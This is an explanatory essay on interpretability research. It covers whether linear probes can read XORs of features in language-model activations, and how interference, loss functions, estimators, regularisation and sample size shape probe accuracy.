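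Marks was not satisfied with this explanation because near-perfect accuracy would take either many such features or a few very clean ones, and either would have surprised him. The square-root law makes a large number seem less implausible, since a thousand weak signals with independent noise can give 94% accuracy. It remains unexplained why a pair as arbitrary as "Alice" and "not" would have that many correlated features.

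The interference explanation is that a model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, which can happen even if the combination of the two has no meaning. The commenter who proposed it pointed to attention heads, the parts of a language model that copy information from earlier words. A head divides a fixed total of attention among the words, so a head that attends to both "Alice" and "not" will attend less to "Alice" when "not" is present.

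For example, suppose a head gives the name 60% of its attention in a statement without "not" and 40% in one with it. If u₁ is the difference between what the head writes for "Alice" and what it writes for "Bob", the effect of the name shrinks from 0.6u₁ to 0.4u₁. This changes only the strength of the effect, which by itself never makes an XOR readable. But suppose a second head gives the name half of its attention in both cases and writes a difference of u₂. The effect of the name is then 0.6u₁ + 0.5u₂ without "not" and 0.4u₁ + 0.5u₂ with it, and these point in different directions unless u₁ and u₂ are parallel. If "not" also shifts the activity in some third direction, the four cells form a tetrahedron, and a linear probe can read the XOR. Ordinary competition for attention is therefore enough to make an XOR readable, as long as it affects some heads more than others.

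This explanation predicts that the XOR should vary much less than the features do, as Marks's principal components show. It also predicts more interference in models that have to squeeze many features into few units. Its author expected XOR probes to score above 50% even in small models, but the results from Pythia-70m neither confirm nor refute this, because the OR rule alone gives 75%. A better test would be to train a toy network that has to learn many features and has no use for their XORs, then increase the number of features and see whether the XORs become easier to read.

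### Could later layers need the XOR?

Shah offered another kind of explanation, that training might reward a model for computing XORs because they let later layers read off any Boolean function of two features. Another commenter added that the early layers run before it is clear which functions a text will require. They might therefore compute many combinations in advance, as in reservoir computing, and later layers would select the useful ones. He suggested testing this in models trained to be sparse, or in small models trained to imitate large ones, where the XORs should disappear if they are speculative computations. Removing them should also make a model worse at learning new tasks from its prompt.

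Marks objected that "has *banana* XOR has *true*" isn't useful for predicting any text. A model could only have learned to compute it by learning to compute XORs indiscriminately, and it's not clear what would then limit the model to pairs of features. The XOR of *a* and *b* can itself be combined with a third feature, then a fourth, and N features have about 2^N such combinations in all.

A model with many independent features cannot represent all of their multi-way XORs linearly. A commenter used a theorem by the mathematician Jürgen Forster to prove that if n features occur in every combination, making all of their multi-way XORs linearly separable takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions. A layer with 5,120 dimensions can therefore do this for at most 24 features. This means that the strongest version of Marks's claim, in which XORs count as features that form further XORs, is false for any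 language model with more than a couple of dozen independent features. The limit does not apply to XORs of only two features. Shah expected XORs of many features to be rare in any case, because they would be less useful to the model and an accidental interaction should get weaker with each additional feature.

Useful XORs are harder to tell from accidental ones in a model's final layer. Lee and Kondor prove that if two models give identical output scores for every input, then under mild conditions an invertible linear map turns one model's final-layer representation into the other's. Any XOR that a linear probe can read from one model can therefore be read from the other. A linear probe can also read it from the output scores, because under the same conditions the final-layer representation is a linear function of the scores. An XOR in the final layer affects the model's output, whether or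 not the effect is useful. The proof does not cover the middle layers, where Marks took his measurements.

### A toy network with readable XORs

Newgas gives a worked example of how a network that needs one Boolean function also makes the others readable. He trained networks to output the AND of every pair of inputs, using a single layer of 1,000 ReLU units in the standard set-up. The networks learned a simple solution in which each unit's weight on each input took one of two values, apparently at random. These were typically +0.1, for about three quarters of the weights, and −0.25 for the rest.

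For any two inputs *a* and *b*, the units therefore fall into four classes. Class A has the positive weight on both inputs, B1 has it only on *a*, B2 only on *b*, and class C has the negative weight on both. If all the other inputs are off and each unit has a constant bias of 0.05, the activity of a unit in each class is:

| Cell | A | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
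| 10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four columns are linearly independent, so some weighted sum of them produces any desired output for the four cells. For AND, *a* and XOR the weights are:

| Readout | A | B1 | B2 | C | Length of the weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* AND *b* | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 8.0 |
| *a* | 4 | 8/3 | −4 | −8/3 | 6.8 |
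| *a* XOR *b* | 0 | 20/3 | 20/3 | −40/3 | 16.3 |

For instance, the XOR readout gives 0.15 × 20/3 = 1 in cell 10 and 0 in cell 11. The formula that Newgas prints for the first input mistakenly reads *b* instead of *a*, since it gives 1 in cell 01 and 0 in cell 10. Exchanging B1 and B2, as in the table, corrects this without changing the length of the weight vector.

The network had to learn only the AND, but a different readout of the same units gives the XOR. The XOR readout needs weights 2.4 times as long as those for *a*. Dividing each class's weight among its units raises this ratio to 3.5, because class C, on which the XOR relies most, contains only about 6% of the units. If every unit has the same amount of independent noise, the XOR readout is also 3.5 times as noisy as the readout for *a*.

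In practice, much of the noise comes from the other inputs. Each shifts the activity of every unit, and the readout has to average out these shifts over the members of each class. Newgas also froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. The readout weights had a similar pattern, in line with the theorem of Hänni and colleagues. The trained weights reduced the loss only by a constant factor.

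This makes readable XORs seem much less surprising. Every unit in the trained network contributes to every output, so a layer that computes ANDs for two unrelated purposes could also make XORs between their features readable. It is unclear how much of this applies to language models, because the toy network has a separate input for each feature, no attention, and a task consisting only of ANDs.

### Should readable XORs ruin other probes?

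Marks had another reason for disbelief. If arbitrary XORs are linearly represented, probes for ordinary features should break down as soon as the data change. Suppose a probe for *a* is trained on data where *b* is always absent. In these data, *a* and *a* XOR *b* are the same label, so training can't distinguish them, but the two labels are opposites when *b* is present.

The probe will learn a mixture of the two. Let *a* and *b* be +1 when present and −1 when absent, and let *x* be +1 when XOR is true and −1 when it is false. Assume that the three have directions at right angles to each other, and that the activity varies *s* times as much along the direction of *x* as along the direction of *a*. This *s* is the relative salience of the XOR. In the training data *x* equals *a*, so the two classes differ by 1 unit along the first direction for every *s* units along the second. With equal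 noise in all directions, the best linear probe weights the directions in the same proportion, and its output is

*a* + s²*x*.

While *b* is absent, this equals (1 + s²)*a*. When *b* is present, *x* is −*a* and the output is (1 − s²)*a*. The probe therefore keeps a fraction

(1 − s²)/(1 + s²)

of its margin. Here is what that does to a probe that was right 99% of the time in training:

| Relative salience of the XOR (s) | Margin kept when *b* flips | Accuracy when *b* flips |
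|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 92% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 70% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | −0.38 | 19% |

Marks's prediction of 50% accuracy corresponds to s = 1, where the XOR is as salient as the feature. Because salience is squared in the formula, an XOR half as salient as the feature harms the probe far less than half as much as an equally salient one. Shah made the same point without the formula, arguing that if *a* is more salient than the XOR, it can overwhelm the XOR, and the probe will still classify every input correctly with slightly less confidence.

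In Newgas's network, the probe with the smallest weights, when trained while *b* is off, reads a mixture of *a* and the XOR. Newgas argued that such a probe would learn *a* rather than the XOR, because common forms of regularisation penalise large weights. The shortest weight vector that separates cell 10 from cell 00 by 1 has weights of 4, 4, −2 and −2 for classes A, B1, B2 and C, and a length of 6.3. This probe outputs 0.2 for cell 00 and 1.2 for cell 10, so its threshold is 0.7. When *b* is on, it outputs 0.3 for cell 01 and 1.0 for cell 11, so it still classifies *a* correctly. The gap between the two outputs is 70% of its size when *b* is off, as it would be with a relative salience of about 0.42.

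Marks's own results fit this explanation. He trained a truth probe on statements starting with "Alice", and it worked well on statements starting with "Bob", as expected if the XOR of name and truth has low salience.

He still saw a problem for anyone who relies on probes, because training data always hold many features fixed, and each fixed feature could shift the probe slightly towards that feature's XOR with *a*. The usual remedy for a misleading correlation is to vary the data, but nobody can vary every feature a model represents. Shah replied that this was an ordinary case of two features that coincide in training and differ later.

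The formula extends to this situation and suggests that Marks's worry has some force. Let S be the sum of s² over all the features that the training data hold fixed. If a fraction f of this total belongs to features that flip in the new data, the probe keeps

(1 + S(1 − 2f))/(1 + S)

of its margin. A hundred fixed features with a relative salience of only 0.1 each give S = 1, and the probe then keeps a fraction 1 − f. It loses a tenth of its margin if ten of the features flip and all of it if they all do. A gradual loss of this kind is closer to what Marks said researchers usually see, which is that probes get steadily worse as the new data become less like the training data.

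With negation, the XOR can be more salient than the feature. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for 3.8 times as much of the truth-related variance as the general one. If the formula's assumptions hold there, s² is 3.8 and the margin becomes −0.58 times its original size. A truth probe trained on affirmative statements would then be wrong about most negated ones. In the middle layers, where the general direction dominates, the same training should produce a probe that classifies most negated statements correctly. Marks found that his probes at layer 14 did not transfer well from unnegated to negated statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that success at this kind of transfer depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. That would make sense if transfer depends mostly on the relative salience of the XOR, which differs between models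 and between layers of the same model.

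## Does the choice of loss function change the result?

Accuracy depends on the number of mistakes, but probes are almost always trained to minimise something else. The lecturers of an introductory course at the University of Toronto explain that a small change in the weights usually leaves every answer as it was, so the number of mistakes has a gradient of zero almost everywhere and gives training no direction for improving the weights. Searching directly for the most accurate linear rule isn't practical either, because the problem is NP-hard in general, as Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) note in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*. Researchers therefore minimise a *loss* that penalises answers by degree. With an XOR label, the choice of loss can move a probe's accuracy from 75% to 50% even when the activations stay the same.

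### Four losses

Let the correct answer be +1 where XOR is true and −1 where it is false. The signed margin *m* is then the probe's output multiplied by the correct answer, and *m* = 1 means that the output equals the correct answer. Each loss is a function of *m*, averaged over the data:

| Loss | Formula | At *m* = 1 | At *m* = 0 | At *m* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 if *m* ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
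| Squared | (1 − *m*)² | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−*m*)) | 0.31 | 0.69 | 3.05 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − *m*) | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The average zero-one loss is the error rate. Linear regression minimises squared loss, logistic regression minimises logistic loss, and a support vector machine minimises hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights. These losses differ most on large mistakes. Zero-one loss is the same for every mistake, whatever its size, while squared loss grows with the square of the distance between the prediction and the target.

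### The additive square

Take an additive representation with four equally common cells. The four signed margins of any linear probe sum to zero there. If both features are readable, a probe can produce any four margins that obey this rule. Here are four possibilities:

| Probe | Margins in 00, 10, 01, 11 | Accuracy | Squared | Logistic | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.693 | 1 |
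| OR rule | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 75% | 4 | 0.997 | 1 |
| OR rule, a tenth the size | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.3 | 75% | 1.03 | 0.697 | 1 |
| AND rule | 1, −⅓, −⅓, −⅓ | 25% | 1.33 | 0.734 | 1 |

(The constant probe's output is exactly on the threshold. Ben-David and colleagues count that as an error, but software assigns such cases to one class or the other, which is right half the time.)

The constant probe has lower squared and logistic loss than any other probe. Both losses are strictly convex, meaning that their graphs curve upwards everywhere, so the average loss over several margins is at least the loss at the average margin, with equality only if the margins are all the same. Since the average margin is zero, the loss is lowest when the margin is zero in every cell. In the online exercise *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks*, the least-squares solution for the four XOR points, with the classes labelled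 0 and 1, has weights of zero and an output of 0.5 everywhere.

Hinge loss is convex but partly linear, so several rules tie for the minimum. As long as no margin exceeds 1, the loss is 1 minus the average margin, and since the average margin is always 0 here, the loss is always 1. The constant rule, the OR rule and even the AND rule, which is wrong in three cells out of four, all reach this minimum. Only zero-one loss is strictly lower for the OR rule, which is 75% accurate, than for the other two. The same activations therefore give chance accuracy, 75% accuracy or no definite result, depending on the loss.

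Even with noise within the cells, the OR rule can't achieve a lower convex loss than the constant, because its average margin over all the data is still zero. The two have equal hinge loss without noise, but normally distributed noise gives the constant the lower loss because it pushes some of the OR rule's margins above 1. The difference is negligible for a probe with small weights.

The loss function affects whether a probe's accuracy is evidence of an interaction. Suppose there is a weak interaction at right angles to the two features, with ε/σ = 0.25. A logistic probe trained on equal cells puts no weight on the features themselves. With the features coded as ±1, flipping the signs of both leaves the XOR unchanged, so flipping the signs of the probe's weights on both leaves the loss unchanged. Because the loss is convex, averaging the original and flipped probes gives a probe with no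 weight on either feature and a loss at least as low. This probe relies on the interaction alone, so its score of Φ(0.25), or 60%, is evidence of an interaction. A probe trained to maximise accuracy would get 75% from the OR rule, which doesn't require an interaction.

Marks used logistic regression on LLaMA-2-13B with equally common cells, so an ideal fit to an additive representation would have scored 50% rather than 75%. But 75% was still the safer bar, because his random split into training and test texts would typically have left each of the four training cells about ten texts above or below the average of 600. Probes trained with squared or logistic loss are sensitive to even small imbalances like this.

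### Unequal cells

Let each feature be present with probability p, independently of the other. With the classes labelled 0 and 1, XOR is a + b − 2ab. The best linear approximation to ab is pa + pb − p², so least squares gives

2p² + (1 − 2p)(a + b).

The probe answers "true" when this exceeds ½.

| p | Output for 00 | Output for 10 and 01 | Output for 11 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 1.62 | 99% |
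| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 91% |
| 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.505 | 0.605 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 84% |

The fitted probe is the OR rule when p is below 0.5, the "not both" rule when p is above 0.5, and a constant when p is exactly 0.5. Logistic regression gives the same result in all three cases.

The jump at p = 0.5 is sudden only if the activity has no noise. The probe's boundary between "true" and "false" is at a + b = ½ + p. For rare features, this is about halfway between 00 and the inputs with one feature, which are at a + b = 1. As p approaches 0.5, the boundary moves towards those inputs. At p = 0.45 it is at 0.95, so if the probe's reading of a + b has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the probe labels about 31% of the inputs with one feature as "false", and its accuracy is about 64% rather than 80%.

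A more general rule covers any weighting of the cells, whether the weights come from natural frequencies or from a researcher's corrections. Let q be the weight of a cell, with the four weights adding up to 1. At the minimum of the squared loss, q(1 − m) must be the same in every cell, since otherwise shifting some margin between two cells would lower the loss. The four values of 1 − m add up to 4, so

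m = 1 − H/q,

where H is the harmonic mean of the four weights (4 divided by the sum of their reciprocals). The probe is right in the cells whose weight exceeds H and wrong in those whose weight falls short of it.

Hinge loss follows a different rule. Its minimum is four times the smallest weight, and a probe reaches it by failing only on the rarest cell. That is also the most accurate thing any probe can do with an additive representation. The next table compares the results, scoring each probe with the same weights that trained it:

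| Weights of 00, 10, 01, 11 (%) | Squared or logistic | Hinge | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 50% | 25% to 75% (tied) | 75% |
| 25.5, 25.5, 25.5, 23.5 | 76.5% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| 81, 9, 9, 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 33.3, 16.7, 16.7, 33.3 | 67% | 67% to 83% (tied) | 83% |
| 40, 12, 8, 40 | 80% | 92% | 92% |

The second row shows that a small imbalance between cells prevents the collapse to a constant. If cell 11's share of the training weight is two percentage points below that of each other cell, a squared or logistic probe becomes a full OR rule. Its outputs are very close to the threshold, but accuracy doesn't measure that distance. The 50% baseline requires exactly equal training weights for the cells.

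In the fourth row, "both off", "one on" and "both on" count equally. A probe trained on XOR with squared or logistic loss would then output "false" for every input. The last row could describe two features that usually occur together. Here too, the squared and logistic probes output "false" everywhere and score 80%, which is possible without using the activity at all, although a linear rule with 92% accuracy exists. To reach 92%, the probe would have to make a large error in the rarest cell, which squared and logistic loss penalize too heavily.

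### What minimising a loss can guarantee

The usual defence of convex losses is that they are *classification calibrated*, which means that minimising the loss also minimises the error rate. Ben-David and colleagues point out that for linear probes this holds only if the best classifier of any kind is linear. The best classifier for XOR on an additive representation is not linear, so the guarantee doesn't apply in the case where it matters most for XOR probes.

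They also prove that the damage can be almost total. For example, suppose 98% of the data lies 0.01 from the boundary of a good rule, on the correct side, and the other 2% lies at a distance of 1 on the wrong side. The rule is right 98% of the time, but every calibrated convex loss is lower for the reversed rule, which is wrong 98% of the time. Reversing the rule gains 0.02 × 1 from the distant points and loses 0.98 × 0.01 on the near ones. In the failing cell of the OR rule, one large negative margin likewise outweighs three small positive ones.

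The guarantees are better if a good rule also keeps its distance from the data. Suppose the activity is scaled so that no vector is longer than 1, and some linear rule is right with a margin of at least M on all but a fraction ν of the inputs. Ben-David and colleagues show that a probe with minimal hinge loss then has an error rate of at most ν(1 + 1/M). No convex loss can guarantee less than half of that, up to a cap of 50%. The worst case for squared loss grows with 1/M², while logistic loss behaves much like the hinge when M is small. This gives some reason to try a hinge-loss probe when a squared-loss one fails, but these bounds describe worst cases, and the tie on the additive square shows that the hinge can fail too.

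### When the loss also shapes the representation

So far, the activations have been fixed and the loss has affected only the readout. The loss can have a much larger effect when it is used to train the whole network, because it then shapes the activations too. The best example is a toy network with 100 inputs and only 50 hidden neurons, trained to output the ReLU of each input. Most inputs are zero at any one time. The network might share its neurons to compute all 100 functions, which is called *computation in superposition*, or it might use one neuron for each of 50 inputs and ignore the rest.

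Braun and colleagues introduced a version of this network in 2025 that seemed to share neurons among its inputs. Ignoring an input gives an average squared error of 1/6 when the input is on, so a network that handles half its inputs perfectly and ignores the others has a loss of 0.083 per input. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all its inputs alike.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to an accident of the design. The network added a copy of its inputs to its outputs, after sending them through a random 1,000-dimensional embedding and back. The round trip was imperfect, so some of each input leaked into the outputs for the others. They showed that this was equivalent to training a plain network on the target

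ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the *mixing matrix* M describes the leaks. The network could lower its loss by fitting Mx as well as the ReLUs.

Several tests supported this explanation. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat 0.083 on sparse inputs. When they replaced M with random numbers, the advantage returned and grew with the numbers' standard deviation, up to about 0.03. They also trained a network with the mixing term and then continued training without it. The network went straight back to the 0.083 level, so the mixing hadn't merely helped it find a good solution. They could not fully explain the weights the network had learned, but the low average loss was clearly poor evidence of the computation it had seemed to show.

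A commenter on an earlier online version, also titled *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, suspected that squared error was part of the problem. A network that computes in superposition computes many things imprecisely and mainly has to limit its worst errors, so the commenter suggested a loss that penalises large errors more heavily. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried this in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, where they removed the mixing term and trained the network to minimise the average fourth power of the error instead of the square.

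With squared loss, an error of 1 on one output and 0 on another gives the same total loss as an error of 0.71 on both. With fourth-power loss, the equivalent error on both outputs rises to 0.84. A higher exponent therefore makes it worthwhile to accept more error overall to avoid a complete failure on any one output.

Under squared error, the network learned half of the functions and ignored the other half, while higher exponents spread the error almost evenly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the error across the 100 functions divided by its mean. It is exactly 1 if half of the errors are zero and the other half are equal. They found 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8. The network that ignores half of its inputs has 28 times the fourth-power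 loss of the network trained on that loss. Larger networks with 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons also spread the error evenly, but the researchers did not check the mechanism there.

In the smaller network they did find a mechanism. Each input strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, with a weight of about 0.34, and weakly inhibits the rest, with a weight of about −0.02. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of these sets. When they moved one input's activity onto another input's set of neurons, the output for the second input always became the largest. The network also shrinks its outputs to about 81% of the correct value, which reduces leakage into the outputs for inputs that are off.

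A network can share its neurons in this way without making XORs readable. Suppose the sets of neurons for inputs *a* and *b* don't overlap, and we replace the weights with their averages. When only *a* is on, its neurons have an activity of 0.34 and *b*'s have zero. When both are on, each group has 0.34 − 0.02 = 0.32. The line from "only *a*" to "only *b*" then crosses the line from "neither" to "both" where both groups have an activity of 0.17, so no linear probe can classify the XOR without error, whatever its loss. Variation in the real weights and overlapping sets might separate the lines slightly.

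Raising the exponent of a *probe's* loss doesn't have a comparable effect. On an additive representation with equal cells, a constant output still minimizes the loss for any exponent above 1. With p = 0.1, exponents of 2 and 4 both produce the OR rule, although the margin in the cells with one feature falls from 0.64 to 0.12. A different loss can redistribute a probe's errors, but it cannot add an interaction that the frozen activity lacks. Similarly, if training under squared error leaves a hidden layer that ignores a feature, no later probe can recover that feature's XORs.

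### Counting errors or forbidding them

The result also depends on how many errors a set of readouts may make and whether they may make them all at once. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, calculated the size of this effect for simple Boolean functions. They gave each of m features a random direction in d dimensions and added up the directions of the k features that were on. Because this sum is an additive representation, they studied functions that a thresholded sum can compute, such as AND, OR and majority, rather than XOR.

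The readout for "i AND j" measures the activity along the directions of i and j and adds the two readings. The total is about 2 if both features are on, 1 if only one is, and 0 if neither is, so a threshold of 1.5 is a natural choice. Because the directions are not exactly at right angles, each reading also has noise with a standard deviation of about √(k/d). There is one readout for each pair of features, and the number of dimensions must be large enough for all of them to work.

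One possible criterion is that every output is right with probability close to 1. If k is so much smaller than m that log k is negligible next to log m, the main danger is a feature that is off but has an unusually high reading. The largest of m normally distributed readings is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average. This distance must stay below the margin of ½, which requires d > 8k log m.

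The other criterion is that the expected number of wrong outputs should be close to zero. Here each pair counts separately. The noise in the sum of two readings is √2 times as large, and about km pairs have exactly one feature on, so the requirement doubles to d > 16k log m. Li and colleagues also worked out what happens with the best threshold instead of 1.5:

| Threshold | Expected number of errors near zero | Every output probably right |
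|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16 k log m | 8 k log m |
| Best choice | 4 k log m | 2 k log m |

The best threshold is close to 2. Few pairs have both features on, so few true ANDs can fall below it, and the margin for pairs with only one feature on almost doubles.

The two criteria differ because the readouts share their readings. If the reading of one active feature happens to be far too high, it can spoil the outputs for a huge number of pairs together. Such an event may be very rare, but it produces so many errors that it dominates the expected number. In one simulation with k = 1,024, all 4,096 random draws had every output right, while the expected number of errors per draw was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. (The number of features was 1,024⁶⁴, which is possible only because Li and colleagues simulated the extreme readings without constructing the features.)

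The gap between expected errors and joint correctness can be described geometrically. All the pairs use readings from the same two pools, one for active features and one for inactive ones, so the combinations of two readings fill a rectangle. If each pair had its own independent noise, the most extreme combinations would lie on a circle enclosing that rectangle. Expected errors depend on the circle, and joint correctness depends on the rectangle. The gap closes when the pools have similar extremes. If log k is close to log m, both criteria need about 32k log k dimensions with either threshold.

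The results so far are for random inputs. If the outputs must be right for *every* choice of up to k active features, the number of dimensions has to grow as k² log m instead of k log m. Other researchers design the code instead of drawing it at random. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives a construction that computes m′ different pairwise ANDs without any error, using a number of neurons proportional to √m′ log m′. Whether a network can compute these functions may therefore depend on whether we require low average error, correct outputs on typical inputs, or correct outputs on all inputs.

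### The worst of the four cells

The natural worst-case score for an XOR probe is its accuracy in its worst cell. If the noise is symmetric around each cell's average, a probe on an additive representation cannot score above 50% on this measure. The four average margins sum to zero, so at least one of them is zero or negative, and the probe is right at most half the time in that cell. This limit holds for every loss function and every weighting of the cells.

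A researcher can also train for the worst case by minimising the largest of the four cell losses instead of their average. Cell frequencies then no longer matter. On an additive representation, squared, logistic and hinge loss all give the constant probe, because any other probe has a negative margin in some cell. This also removes the tie under hinge loss.

The worst-cell score is biased downwards, since the lowest of four noisy estimates is usually too low. With ten test examples per cell, a probe whose true accuracy is 75% in every cell would have an average worst-cell score of about 60%. A score well above 50% in all four cells is therefore strong evidence of an interaction, but a low score in one small cell may be due to chance.

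## Do the estimator, the regularisation and the sample change the result?

Two linear probes trained on the same examples can score 50% and 100% on the same XOR in the same activations if they use different *estimators*, the procedures that turn training data into probe weights. The common estimators differ mainly in how they handle variation within each class. With an XOR label, that variation includes the two features themselves, which tend to be far more salient than their XOR.

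### What each estimator computes

Let d be the mean activity of the XOR-true examples minus that of the XOR-false examples. Let S be the within-class covariance matrix of the activity, which records how much each unit varies and how the units vary together.

| Estimator | Weights | Assumption about variation within a class |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | d | Equal in all directions |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | S⁻¹d | Normal, with the same covariance in both classes |
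| Ridge regression | Minimise squared loss plus a penalty on large weights | None stated, but close to LDA |
| Logistic regression | Minimise logistic loss, usually with the same penalty | None |
| Support vector machine | Minimise hinge loss plus the penalty | None; only examples near or beyond the boundary matter |

Difference in means requires computing only the two class averages. LDA multiplies the difference between them by S⁻¹, the inverse of the within-class covariance, which lowers the weight on directions where members of the same class vary a lot.

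These estimators are closely related. *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction* (Jung, 2016) explains that least squares gives the same direction as LDA when there are enough examples. Adding a constant α to every unit's variance in S gives LDA at α = 0 and approaches the difference in means as α grows without limit. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proves that logistic regression also gives the LDA direction if the data are unlimited and the classes have equal covariance. If the classes are perfectly separable, unpenalised logistic regression has no finite solution. Its weights keep growing, and their direction approaches that of the boundary with the largest margin, which is the solution of a hard-margin support vector machine.

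XOR violates the assumptions of both difference in means and LDA. Within each class, activity varies far more along the directions of *a* and *b* than in other directions. The two classes also have different covariances, because every blue picture is a diamond when XOR is true and a square when it is false. LDA pools these covariances, so the opposite correlations between colour and shape cancel out. LDA is therefore not the ideal classifier here, but it still discounts the variation due to *a* and *b*.

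### A weak XOR and a thousand examples

As before, *a*, *b* and their XOR, *x*, are each +1 or −1. A layer has three noise-free units with activities *a*, *b* and 0.1*x*, so each feature has a salience of 1 and the interaction has a size of 0.1. The sample has 1,000 random examples, 500 from each class.

The class means differ by 0.2 in the third unit, so difference in means gives this unit a weight of 0.2, and the XOR contributes 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the score. The weights on *a* and *b* should be zero. But the average of *a* over 500 random examples is typically off by 1/√500, or 0.045, and the difference between two such averages is typically off by 0.063. Since *a* is ±1, this chance imbalance contributes about 0.063 to the score, three times as much as the XOR. The imbalance in *b* contributes another 0.063.

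Working through the cells gives a simple condition. The probe classifies both XOR-true cells correctly only if their counts differ by fewer than five out of 500, and the same goes for the XOR-false cells. Each has about an 18% chance of happening. With the threshold at zero and equally common test cells, the results are:

| Cells the probe gets right | Accuracy | Share of random samples |
|---|---|---|
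| All four | 100% | 3% |
| Three | 75% | 29% |
| Two | 50% | 68% |

In the last case, the probe classifies by colour or shape instead of XOR. Getting all four cells right in 95% of samples would take about 100,000 examples per sample. Halving the interaction would multiply that size by 16, because the XOR's contribution is proportional to the square of the interaction, while chance imbalances shrink only with the square root of the sample size.

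Least squares fits the labels exactly, with a weight of 10 on the third unit and zero on the others. Unpenalised logistic regression also separates the sample perfectly.

LDA can fail here because the third unit doesn't vary within a class, so S has no inverse. Jung notes that the usual workaround, a pseudo-inverse, doesn't maximise LDA's criterion in such cases. In this example, the pseudo-inverse gives zero weight to the only unit that carries the XOR, and the probe scores 50%. Using the total covariance instead of the within-class covariance gives the least-squares answer. Adding a little noise to the third unit also solves the problem.

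Difference in means would have worked in this example if the cells had been exactly equal in size, but equal cells are not always enough. With equal cells, d is the interaction vector multiplied by −½. If the interaction points partly along the direction of *a*, the score includes a contribution from *a* that more data cannot remove. When the interaction is a tenth as salient as *a*, a cosine above 0.1 between the two directions is enough to make the probe fail.

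Overlap of this kind is likely if XORs come from interference. In the earlier example of two attention heads, "not" weakened what the first head wrote for the name, so the interaction lies along that head's direction, u₁. If u₁ and the second head's direction, u₂, are at right angles and equally long, the name contributes five times as much as the XOR to a difference-in-means score, and the probe classifies by the name. Least squares would subtract u₂ from u₁, which cancels the name and leaves the XOR.

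### How a penalty can hide the XOR

Ridge regression adds a penalty λ times the sum of the squared weights to the average squared loss. On equal cells, its weight on the third unit is 0.1/(0.1² + λ), so its prediction is *x* multiplied by

0.01/(0.01 + λ).

With λ = 0.1, predictions shrink to 9% of the target. R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain, falls to 1 − 0.91² = 0.17. Accuracy is still 100% because every prediction has the right sign. The choice between reporting R² and accuracy therefore determines whether a researcher would conclude that the XOR is nearly absent or perfectly readable.

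With random samples, a strong penalty eventually lowers accuracy too. The penalty shrinks the weight on a faint direction far more than the weights on salient ones, so the chance imbalances in *a* and *b* regain their influence:

| Penalty (λ) | Prediction as a share of the target | R² | All four cells right with 1,000 random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | Always |
| 0.01 | 50% | 0.75 | Practically always |
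| 0.1 | 9% | 0.17 | 97% of samples |
| 1 | 1% | 0.02 | 12% of samples |
| No limit (difference in means) | 0% | 0 | 3% of samples |

(The second and third columns assume equal cells, and the last assumes 500 examples per class.)

Difference in means is the limit of an infinitely strong penalty, and logistic regression has the same limit when the classes are equally large. This casts doubt on the reasoning in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), which compares a penalised logistic probe with difference in means to isolate the effect of the penalty, on the grounds that difference in means has no regularisation. The first step of gradient descent from zero weights also goes in the difference-in-means direction, so stopping training very early has much the same effect on an XOR probe as a heavy penalty.

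A penalty's value means little without the sample size and the scale of the activations. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, use the ridge formula

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where X contains the activations and Y the labels. XᵀX is a sum over examples rather than an average, so with 1,000 examples, the λ of 0.1 above corresponds to 100 in this formula. Li and Subramani also found that the largest activations in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B were around 8,000, against 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Multiplying all activations by 10 makes a given penalty a hundred times weaker, so the same λ could be negligible in one model and severe in another.

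A common remedy is to standardise the units by dividing each unit's activity by its standard deviation. This works perfectly in the three-unit example, because one unit carries only the XOR. In a language model, thousands of units each carry a little of the XOR and a lot of other features, so standardising them would leave the XOR about as faint as before.

Default settings can still be adequate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) trains logistic probes on unscaled activations with C = 1.0, the default regularisation setting in the scikit-learn library. With this setting and 1,000 examples divided equally among the cells, a probe on the three units would get every XOR right and assign each correct answer a probability of about 84%.

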